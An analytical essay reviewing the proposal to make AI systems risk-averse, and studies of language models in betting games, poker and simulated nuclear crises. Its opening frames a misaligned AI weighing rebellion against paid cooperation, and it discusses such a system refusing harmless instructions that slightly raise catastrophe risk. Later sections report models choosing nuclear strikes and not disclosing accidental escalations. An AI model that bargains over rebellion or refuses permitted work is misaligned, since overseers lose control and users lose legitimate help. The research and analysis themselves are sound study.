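In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should deliberately make AI systems averse to risk. They are concerned about a future system whose goals conflict with its developers' and which could try to seize control. Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If it is risk-neutral about resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half of all resources to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion. A sufficiently risk-averse system would accept much less.

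They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

with α = 0.01 per dollar as the main example. This utility can never exceed 1, however great the wealth. If a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing, rebelling is worth at most 0.50. If the system is only 51% sure that its developers will pay what they promise, an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−x/100)). This is greater than 0.50 when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393.

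Too much risk aversion would defeat the purpose. A system with a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10 should prefer the 51% chance of the larger payment. It does when α is 0.01, but if α were above about 0.07, it would steal the $10.

The same formula gives rare losses enormous weight. An agent that followed it exactly would refuse any prize, however large, that came with more than a 1-in-22,000 chance of losing $1,000. For a loss of $10,000, the limit is about 1 in 10⁴³. Forethought notes that an α 10,000 times smaller could also work, which would move the 1-in-22,000 limit to a loss of $10 million. A developer who wanted an agent to weigh ruin sensibly in business would probably not choose the larger α.

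### Refusals and lost value

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that such a system might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Their answer is that it would still expect to be paid for obeying, and could use the money to soften the catastrophe if it came. If q is the chance that it could do so, it would tolerate an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to

1 / (1 − q).

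At q = 90%, the limit is a factor of ten, which a harmless instruction can easily exceed when the initial risk is tiny. For example, the system would refuse an instruction that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million, a thousandfold increase, unless q was above 99.9%. They therefore advise against giving a risk-averse system the unrestricted goal of maximizing human welfare, and prefer goals based on following instructions within set limits.

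The proposal concerns resources that the system itself controls, so the system need not invest a customer's money timidly. Hedge funds already pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and Forethought suggests doing the same with AI. Another option is to let users choose how risk-averse a model is. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with a CVaR-based aversion to harmful outputs that users can adjust without retraining. However, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns that agents matched to reckless users could threaten other people.

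### Training the character

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether training could produce the character that Thornley and MacAskill describe. They wrote 12 versions of the description, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". For each version, one copy of a model acted as a teacher, with the description in its prompt. A second copy, without the description, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty and learned to answer more as the teacher would. The questions did not include the two-option gambles with stated probabilities that the researchers later used as a test.

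The two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on that test, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The order was different on tests in new formats, where the best of the 12 versions of each Qwen model made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on worked gambles. Choosing the best of 12 somewhat overstates how well the method works. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better.

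The retrained models erred towards both too much risk and too much caution. When the researchers asked for an open-ended allocation instead of providing a list of options, models trained on worked gambles often put the whole budget into the risky choice. The larger Gemma model trained on the character was too cautious on every question designed to check its exact degree of risk aversion.

A high score on the main test does not mean that a model weighs ruin correctly. In one sample question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles:

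| Gamble | Chance of losing the $70,000 | Otherwise gains | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target choice | 14% | $28,000 | +$14,280 |
| Alternative | 22% | $890,000 | +$678,800 |

A Kelly player would reject both gambles if the loss left nothing. But if even one cent remained, a Kelly player forced to choose would take the alternative. The target choice is right under the prescribed formula but too cautious by most other standards. Ruin is also fairly likely in both gambles, so this question, like the even-odds bets given to Mistral, can't show how a retrained model would treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy.

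Character training had little effect on general knowledge, but it made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In a long game, this could counteract the caution, as heavy discounting does. The measurements come from survey-style questions, so they do not show whether the models would take more risks over many moves.

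## Betting games in which the bankroll can run out

In a betting game, unlike in a single gamble, each loss leaves the player with less to bet in later rounds. Language models have gone bankrupt in many such games, but some of the games cannot be won, which affects what can be concluded from a bankruptcy.

### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six small or older language models $100 each and a slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average. Each round, the model could bet, or stop and keep its balance. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake between $5 and $100.

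In this game, stopping at once gives the highest expected wealth and the highest growth rate, and a risk-averse player would also stop. Only a player who enjoys risk or needs a particular sum has a reason to bet.

The researchers also varied the prompt using five optional additions: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximize its reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each combination of additions under each betting rule.

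| Model | Went broke, $10 bets | Went broke, own choice of stake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% |

The low figures for $10 bets are weak evidence of caution, because a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose $100, and the models played only two to nine rounds on average.

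With freely chosen stakes, the bankruptcy rate in four of the models also rose with additions to the prompt, from 11.5% with none to 59% with all five.

### Choosing again after a loss

Free choice also allows bigger bets, which could explain the bankruptcies without any change in behavior. To check this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to stake the maximum every time, and the other could stake any amount up to it. With all five additions in the prompt and a maximum of $70, three commercial models went broke in 7% of games on average when the stake was fixed. When they could choose, they made smaller bets but went broke in 53% of games on average.

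A second experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Went broke | Average bet | Bet again after a first loss | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

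The rules with the smallest average bets produced the most bankruptcies. A fixed stake of $70 limits play, because after one loss the player has $30 left and the next bet would take all of it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama also usually stopped after its first loss when it picked a stake once, even though its average choice of about $37 left enough for another bet. It kept going only when it could choose a new amount.

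Lee and colleagues interpret this as loss chasing, which means betting more to win back losses. They measured it by the share of its balance that a model staked. After a single loss, this share rose by 58% on average when models chose their stakes, compared with 10% when the stake was fixed.

Much of that increase could be an artifact of the measure. A player who bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has gone from staking 30% of the balance to staking 43%, a relative increase of 43% even though the bet is the same. The measure also counts every decrease as zero, so a player who varied the stake at random would appear to escalate. The share of the balance that the models bet also rose after wins, by 28%, which chasing losses does not explain.

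The models' written reasoning somewhat supports this interpretation. Five of the six models used more phrases about recovering money when they chose their own stakes. However, the researchers counted keywords, which can include replies that warn against chasing losses. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 mini mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses and then warns against it. The Llama experiment is better evidence because it shows that the model nearly always went broke when it could keep adjusting its stake, whatever its reason for continuing.

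### Could a target justify the bets?

A gambler who needs a certain sum can be right to make large bets in a losing game. Suppose the player has $100 and needs $200. Bold play begins with a bet of $50, because a win adds $100 and reaches the target. If the bet loses, the player stakes the remaining $50, and a win brings the balance to $150. Continuing in this way gives a 21% chance of getting from $50 to $200, so the chance from the start is

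0.3 + 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.447,

or about 45%. A player who always bets $10 doubles the money only about 26% of the time, and stakes about $482 in total on average, compared with $106 for the bold player.

A large bet doesn't prove that a model undervalues ruin. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost everything on its first bet in 320 of its 769 bankruptcies, but betting the whole $100 at once is what a player trying to reach $300 should do, and it works 30% of the time.

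A player with a target should finish either broke or with more money than at the start. The researchers' averages make it possible to work out how much the models had left when they did not go broke:

| Model, choosing its own stakes | Total staked per game | Games that ended with money left | Average balance in those games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $128 | 79% | $113 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $82 | 94% | $99 |
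| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | 52% | $141 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $483 | 80% | $61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $570 | 28% | $146 |
| Gemma 2 9B | $182 | 95% | $88 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku played about 28 rounds a game with an average bet of $18. It went broke in a fifth of its games and typically lost money in the others, so its play did not protect the balance or give it a good chance of a large gain. Llama had money left in only 28% of games, and in those it finished ahead on average. A bold player aiming for $146 would reach it about 63% of the time.

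Gemini's results come closest to those of a player aiming for a target balance. Its average balance when it survived was $141. Bold play would reach that amount about 66% of the time, and Gemini survived 52% of the time. The comparison is rough because these averages combine games with different prompts and possibly different targets. Llama's gap is probably too large to be explained by this mixing.

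### Goals that move

A second game tested more directly what happens when a model sets itself a goal. In each round, the model could take its money and leave or choose one of three gambles that all lose money on average. In the version for the two open models, Llama and Gemma, the safest gamble paid 1.8 times the stake 50% of the time and the riskiest paid nine times the stake 10% of the time, so both returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet.

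Telling the models to set a goal raised the bankruptcy rate from 19% to 36%. They also chose the riskiest gamble in about 40% of decisions, up from about 30%. The increase in bankruptcies came almost entirely from the four commercial models. Llama's rate rose by only 4 percentage points, and Gemma's hardly changed. Telling the models to maximize their reward had no clear effect in this game.

Some of this risk-taking is sensible. A model that has to set a target may think it is being asked to finish with more money than it has, and if every bet loses money on average, it can only do that by taking risks. The riskiest gamble also takes fewer bets to reach a target far above the current bankroll.

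But the models often raised their targets during play. They did so in 25% to 37% of games, depending on the model group and the prompt, counting only goals they stated outright. The justification for bold play depends on a fixed target. On the slot machine, a bold player who tries to double the money and, after succeeding, tries to double it again has about a 20% chance of completing both steps. A player who raises the target every time will eventually go broke.

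Being able to choose the stake had less effect here than on the slot machine, and mostly made games longer. The maximum bet had a stronger effect. Bankruptcies rose from 6% at a fixed stake of $10 to 47% at $70.

### What changed when models knew the odds

A model that is told the slot machine's payout and chance of winning has enough information to work out that the game loses money. Stating both figures lowered the bankruptcy rate only a little, by 5 to 8 percentage points compared with other prompts that had the same number of additions.

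A stronger instruction told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximize expected value. These are the bankruptcy rates when models could choose their stakes, up to $70:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% |

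Gemini and Gemma could evidently stop betting when the instruction gave them the conclusion as well as the figures, which suggests that their earlier betting came from a failure of reasoning rather than a stable preference for risk. But the instruction also identifies the best action, so the models may simply have followed it as a command. Llama still went broke in nearly half of its games with this instruction.

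Sample games in the prompt can also affect how often a model goes broke. Gemini went broke in 21% of games after reading a sample game with cautious bets, and in 52% after reading one with rising bets. The other models showed no clear difference. The samples recorded too high a balance after a win, which made rising bets look more profitable.

Lee and colleagues looked for traces of this behavior inside Llama and Gemma. The networks' internal activity just before a bet weakly predicted how aggressively the model would bet, explaining 7% to 27% of the variation, depending on the game and model. The researchers then averaged the activity before unusually bold bets, subtracted the average before unusually cautious ones, and added the difference to the network while it played. This raised the share of the balance that the models staked, and removing the same pattern lowered it by 4 to 5 percentage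 points. On other tasks, seven of ten tests with Gemma went as predicted, but the researchers had set a pass mark of eight in advance. The experiments show that changing a network's internal activity can change the size of its bets, but they do not explain where the tendency came from.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behavior and do not suggest that the models feel cravings. The term fits some models much better than others. For example, the two GPT models never went broke without the additions to the prompt in the experiments that matched the maximum bet.

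### A season of football betting

A model can't beat the slot machine, but in *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) it might make a profit by predicting football matches better than a bookmaker. Each model received years of match results, player statistics and past odds. It then bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season one matchday at a time, writing its own prediction programs and receiving new results as it went.

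The instructions were to maximize the bankroll's long-term growth, so the Kelly criterion is the right standard here. Five leading models of early 2026 each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Runs ending with nothing | Prediction error above the bookmaker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
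| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

All five models lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs lost everything. Much of this happened because the models' forecasts on the bets they placed were worse than those implied by the bookmaker's odds. The last column shows this by comparing log loss, which is higher when a forecaster gave less probability to what happened.

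That difference has a direct meaning for a gambler. If the odds included no profit for the bookmaker, a player who made full Kelly bets would see the logarithm of wealth change on each bet by

bookmaker's log loss − player's log loss.

At GPT-5.4's level, that is a loss of about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet, and at Kimi K2.5's, nearly 8%. The real odds also included a margin of about 5.3%, so even a player whose forecasts matched the bookmaker's would have lost about 5% of every pound staked. Such a player has no advantage, so their Kelly stake is zero.

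A model had to place at least one bet on every matchday to move on, but it could bet just a penny. Betting a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have risked £1.20 of the £220 bankroll and lost about 6 pence on average. A model with no advantage could therefore have finished the season almost even.

The first match shows how a model could follow a sound staking rule and still bet far too much. Burnley, newly promoted, were playing the champions, Manchester City. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 had built a program that gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. Each pound staked would win seven, so the full Kelly share was

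(7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7 = 0.315.

The program used a quarter of this, or about 8%, so the model bet £17 of its £220. The calculation was correct for the model's forecast, but if the bookmaker's figure was right, the model should have bet nothing. Burnley lost, two smaller bets on the same match also failed, and the model ended the day £28 down.

A program that bets where its forecasts disagree with the odds will also tend to select its own worst mistakes. Burnley looked like good value only because the forecast was so far off. The same run recovered after Claude rebuilt the program to stay closer to the bookmaker's odds, and it finished with about the same bankroll it had started with.

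The average losses are therefore mainly evidence of overconfident forecasts, an error like the delivery robot's wrong estimate of the danger, and only weak evidence about whether a model gives ruin the right weight.

One GPT-5.4 run found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the bookmaker's and rightly made only penny bets on 60% of matchdays. The best GPT-5.4 run staked a flat 8% of its bankroll on each bet, lost ten in a row, and recovered because of a single bet that returned ten times its stake. The second run looks far better if judged by profit alone.

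A person with two years of football forecasting experience spent up to a week on a strategy that placed only 39 bets and made 5.1% over the same season. By its own estimates, the strategy would lose money 38% of the time. One season is too short to show that the person had an advantage, but the small number of bets suggests a much stricter standard for when to bet.

### Staking rules that never reached the bet

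Bankruptcy is better evidence of a staking problem than an ordinary loss is. A player who stakes a fixed share of the current bankroll on one match at a time can lose most of it but never all of it, because the stake shrinks with the bankroll. After 50 straight losses at 5% a bet, about 8% of the money is left. To lose everything, a player has to stop shrinking the bets or place several bets at once that add up to the whole bankroll.

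Nearly every model in KellyBench discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning. In nine of the 25 runs it then placed bets without any principled rule for their size, and in seven it wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting. (A run could show both faults.) Grady and colleagues describe several ways in which the rule and the bet came apart:

| Model | Staking rule or plan | What happened |
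|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, one run | A correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake | Faulty commands kept the function from running, and one of them bet 98% of the bankroll by accident |
| Kimi K2.5, another run | A Kelly calculation for the final bet | The model overrode it and staked everything |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run | Bets in proportion to the bankroll | The code used a fixed figure of £200 instead of the current balance |
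| Gemini 3.1 Pro, another run | Kelly code | The model made flat bets of £10 until it went broke |
| GPT-5.4, all runs | Long discussions of Kelly betting | The model used simpler rules, mostly a flat share of the bankroll |

These cases need different explanations. The accidental bet was a failure of execution, so it isn't evidence of how Kimi weighed the risk. The decision to override the calculation and stake everything is much closer to misweighting ruin. GPT-5.4's simpler rules may not have been a mistake, since a small flat share can be safer than a Kelly stake based on a bad forecast. The £200 error happened in the most profitable Gemini run, where it stopped the bets from growing with the winnings. If the bankroll had fallen, the same error would have kept the bets too large.

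Models also failed to act on what they had learned. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reports that correctly identified faults in its forecasts, including a fixed 25% chance of a draw for every match, but it did not fix them. In seven of the 25 runs, the model never updated its forecasting program after the first version. Models lost an average of 11% in runs where they adapted fully and 70% in runs where they never adapted, although stronger models were also more likely to adapt.

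Better instructions may help. Experts in quantitative betting wrote a 52-point checklist for a sophisticated strategy, and when Claude Opus 4.6 received it in advance, its average loss over three runs was 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers instead did not improve its results. Across the benchmark, strategies that scored 5 points or fewer on the checklist went bankrupt about 55% of the time, compared with about 8% for those that scored 11 to 18. Some link between score and bankruptcy is expected because the checklist awards points for Kelly staking.

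Grady and colleagues list several contests and simulations that test models on financial trading, including StockBench, which covers several months of stock prices, and AI-Trader, which follows live markets in US shares and cryptocurrencies. As with football betting, profits in these tests are hard to interpret, because a trader who loses may have taken too much risk or had no advantage, and a reckless trader can easily finish first over a short period.

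### Poker with a shrinking stack

Poker makes it easier to separate the size of a player's reserves from the quality of their forecasts, because an experimenter can change the number of chips and keep everything else the same. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with six leading models in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The models played no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player may bet all their chips at any time.

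Each table had six players with 1,000 chips each. In every hand, two players made forced bets called blinds, which were 5 and 10 chips at the start. The researchers recorded how often a model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised before then. When every seat had the same model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 20%.

The researchers then raised the larger blind in three steps to 50, 100 and 200 chips. The table shows the average change per step, in percentage points:

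| Model | Hands entered | Hands raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Most models became more cautious as the blinds rose. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising and kept entering many hands, while Gemini hardly changed. When the blinds stayed the same and only one player's stack was cut to 500 or 100 chips, most models entered fewer hands, GPT-5.4 mostly raised less, and Gemini again played as before.

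The poker result doesn't test loss chasing, although the models took fewer risks when they had fewer chips, which looks like the opposite behavior. The experimenter had removed the chips, so the models hadn't lost them in play, and each decision depended only on a description of the current hand, with no record of earlier ones. The slot-machine prompts, by contrast, listed every past result and pointed out losing streaks. A poker test of loss chasing would have to let the models lose the chips themselves and give them a record of those losses.

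It is also unclear whether the extra caution was correct. A player who folds still has to pay the blinds. If the smaller blind is half the larger one, a player at a six-seat table pays 15 chips every six hands at the lowest level and 300 at the highest. With 1,000 chips, someone who folded every hand would last about 400 hands at the lowest level but only 20 at the highest. As the blinds rise, a player who waits for excellent cards can run out of chips before getting them, so entering fewer hands could increase the chance of ruin.

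The prompt also gave the models no aim. It listed their position, the pot odds and the remaining stacks as things to consider, but did not specify whether to win as many chips as possible or stay in the game as long as possible. These two aims can require different choices when chips are short.

Rong and colleagues measured the models' style of play, not their skill, and their win rates do not show which style was best. When six different models shared a table, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini won 8%; an equal share would have been about 17%. These figures do not include what each model lost in the other hands. A player who enters many hands will usually win more of them but can still lose chips overall.

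## Strategic games with a shared catastrophe

Unlike ruin in a betting game, which harms only the player who loses, a nuclear disaster can destroy every side in a crisis, and all of them help decide whether it happens. A player who refuses every risk will lose each dispute to a player who accepts some, so even a careful player may have good reason to take a small chance of ruin.

### When risking a shared disaster is rational

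Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, asked how a state could gain by threatening a war that would destroy it too, since an opponent would not believe a threat to start such a war on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance". The state takes a step, such as putting its forces on alert, that creates a small risk of a war neither side wants. Both sides then bear that risk until one backs down.

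Strategists call this brinkmanship, and the political scientist Robert Powell modeled it mathematically in the 1980s. In his model, two sides raise the risk of disaster until one gives way or the disaster happens. A side's resolve is the highest risk it would accept in order to win. The danger comes from each side's uncertainty about the other's resolve. If both knew, the less resolute side would give way at once, and neither would run any risk.

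In a simple example game, two states claim the same territory. Each is equally likely to value it at 10 or at 2, and neither knows the other's value. They decide simultaneously whether to hold firm or back down. A state that backs down gets nothing, and a state that holds firm alone gets the territory. If both hold firm, there is a 6% chance of a war in which each loses 100. If there is no war, a coin toss decides who gets the territory.

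The game has an equilibrium, meaning that neither state could do better by changing its plan alone, in which a state holds firm only if it values the territory at 10. Half of its opponents then back down, so holding firm is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (0.94 × 5 − 0.06 × 100) = +4.35.

For a state that values the territory at 2, holding firm is worth

½ × 2 + ½ × (0.94 × 1 − 0.06 × 100) = −1.53,

so it backs down. A state that holds firm accepts a 3% chance of war. It does so only because the opponent may give way. If it knew that the opponent would hold firm too, holding firm would be worth −1.3, and it should back down.

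Suppose a state values the territory at 10, would lose 100 in a war, and faces opponents who back down half the time. It should hold firm as long as the risk of war if both sides hold firm is below about 14%. It gives war too little weight if it holds firm at a 20% risk, and too much if it backs down at 6%. This threshold depends on the size of the loss. If the state would lose only 10 in a war, it should hold firm at any risk short of certainty.

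### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each met both of the others six times and played one game against a copy of themselves, which makes 21 games. On every turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options described in words. Each option also had a number that the models could not see:

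| Number | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to where they were before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a full-scale nuclear attack |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

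The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game immediately. The threats at 850 and 950 counted for no more than a threat at 350 unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

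Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an option at 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps more severe. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the model whose choice was replaced learned that the move was an accident. This comes close to Schelling's threat, since a model that issued the final warning at 950 had a 5% to 15% chance of starting an all-out nuclear war. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended.

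The table shows how far each model went. Each has 14 results, because a game against a copy counts twice.

| Model | Reached 125 or above | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000.

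Accounts of the study disagree about what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear threats in the headline but to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) applies it to decisions to deploy nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to games with a nuclear detonation.

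Both versions come from the paper. In 95% of games, both sides made nuclear signals, meaning moves at 125 or above. Also in 95% of games, or 20 of the 21, at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical use. But that range includes the threats at 850 and 950, which Payne notes models made three times before anyone had used a weapon. Even if those threats came in three different games and nobody used a weapon later in any of them, 17 games with actual use remain. The models therefore used nuclear weapons in 17 to 20 of the 21 games, sometimes perhaps by accident.

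### A war with almost no cost

The rules attached almost no penalty to nuclear war, so these results do not show that the models gave it too little weight. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. An all-out attack gained territory, and could win the game, unless the other side launched one on the same turn. If war were penalized this lightly in the small game above, a state would be right to hold firm at nearly any risk of war.

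Escalation also benefited models directly, because a model could gain territory by choosing a higher option than its opponent. In Schelling's theory, escalation helps only if it frightens the opponent into retreat, and retreats were uncommon in Payne's games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear use, but in Payne's paper that figure covers every nuclear-level move, including threats. For moves at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. The chance to gain territory by escalating also makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which could only lose ground.

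Some prompts explicitly recommended escalation. The only deliberate all-out attack came in a scenario that told both sides that an enemy strike was imminent and that failure to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that believed this would attack because it weighted ruin heavily. However, Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, points out that the models showed little horror at nuclear war despite reminders of its consequences. Those reminders evidently did not stop them from using smaller nuclear weapons.

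Deadlines seemed to have the largest effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it reached 450 in only one of six results and lost all four games against other models, which learned to exploit its restraint. With a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six of eight games. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and had no later chance to recover, so it chose a limited nuclear strike and won. This resembles bold play by a gambler who must reach a target by morning. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways.

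The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* also objects that accidents could only make moves more severe and that Payne counted the resulting moves as the models' behavior. It points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at 450 or above in no more than 11% of its moves. A game counts toward the 95% if it includes even one such move.

Panda and Reddie (2026), two wargame specialists, argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games like this provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. That would place the cause in the training data, but nobody has tested this by retraining a model on different texts.

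The scenario may affect the outcome as much as the model does. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, describes simulations with detailed scenarios, including a conflict over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and their use was usually limited. Most simulations ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

### Making the disaster worse

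Two faults could make an agent reckless in a crisis. An agent is indifferent to disaster if making the disaster worse would not change its choice, and insensitive to probability if making the disaster more likely would not change its choice. An agent can have one fault without the other. For example, someone who refuses every flight because planes sometimes crash ignores the odds but cares about crashing. To tell the faults apart, an experimenter has to vary the size of the disaster and its probability separately, and Payne's games varied neither.

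In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models tasks such as resisting an invasion or fighting a pandemic. The models chose from a list of actions that included one catastrophic option, which was a nuclear strike in the war scenarios. A second model reported the results of each action and made about three-quarters of them setbacks. Most models sometimes took the catastrophic action within 30 rounds, at rates from 13% to 99%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios.

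The researchers then changed the descriptions in the prompt for one model, GPT-4o. It took the catastrophic action less often when the prompt described worse consequences, and more often when the prompt described the action as more effective or when setbacks were more frequent. The importance of the task had no clear effect. Giving GPT-4o the option to stop also made the catastrophic action much rarer. When its instructions required it to get permission first, it took the action in no more than about 1% of runs.

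The prospect of disaster therefore affected GPT-4o's choices, even though it often chose a disastrous action. The experiment can't show whether it did so too often, because the prompts described the consequences in words and gave no numbers to compare with the benefits. It also didn't test how the model would treat a small chance of catastrophe, since the harm followed from the action itself.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios about dangers such as arms races, most of them structured like well-known two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting if the other gives way, but if both defect, the result is a catastrophe for both.

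Most models avoided a shared catastrophe more reliably than a smaller shared loss. The models reached the best joint outcome in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and 77% of Chicken scenarios. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 8% and 87%. Cobben and colleagues attribute the difference to the catastrophic payoff in Chicken. Self-interest could also explain part of it, because defecting is always the better reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma but is the worse reply in Chicken if the opponent defects.

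Attempts to help the players coordinate sometimes made the outcome worse. In Chicken, the share of games in which both players defected rose from 6% to 26% when they could exchange messages, and to 38% with binding contracts. Models that learned the other side would give way often defected, which is the right response if the opponent does give way. But each model was playing a copy of itself, which could reason the same way. These crashes seem to come more from mispredicting the opponent than from giving too little weight to the crash.

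### Making the disaster likelier

A game first played with people can test sensitivity to probability. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and keeps the rest. If the pool has less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money with a known probability p. The players reach the target exactly if each pays a fair share of 20 units over the ten rounds.

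If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, which is 36 when p is 10% and 4 when p is 90%. If everyone pays a fair share, each keeps 20 for certain. Reaching the target is therefore better on average only when p is above 50%. Everyone paying nothing is always an equilibrium, however, because no player can reach the target alone.

Six copies of each model played together at 11 levels of risk. The usual prompt said that the group "must" reach the target but did not specify what each player should aim for. In another version, the prompt used neutral language and told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. These are the average amounts paid:

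| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff stated, no risk | Own payoff stated, 10% risk | Own payoff stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
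| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

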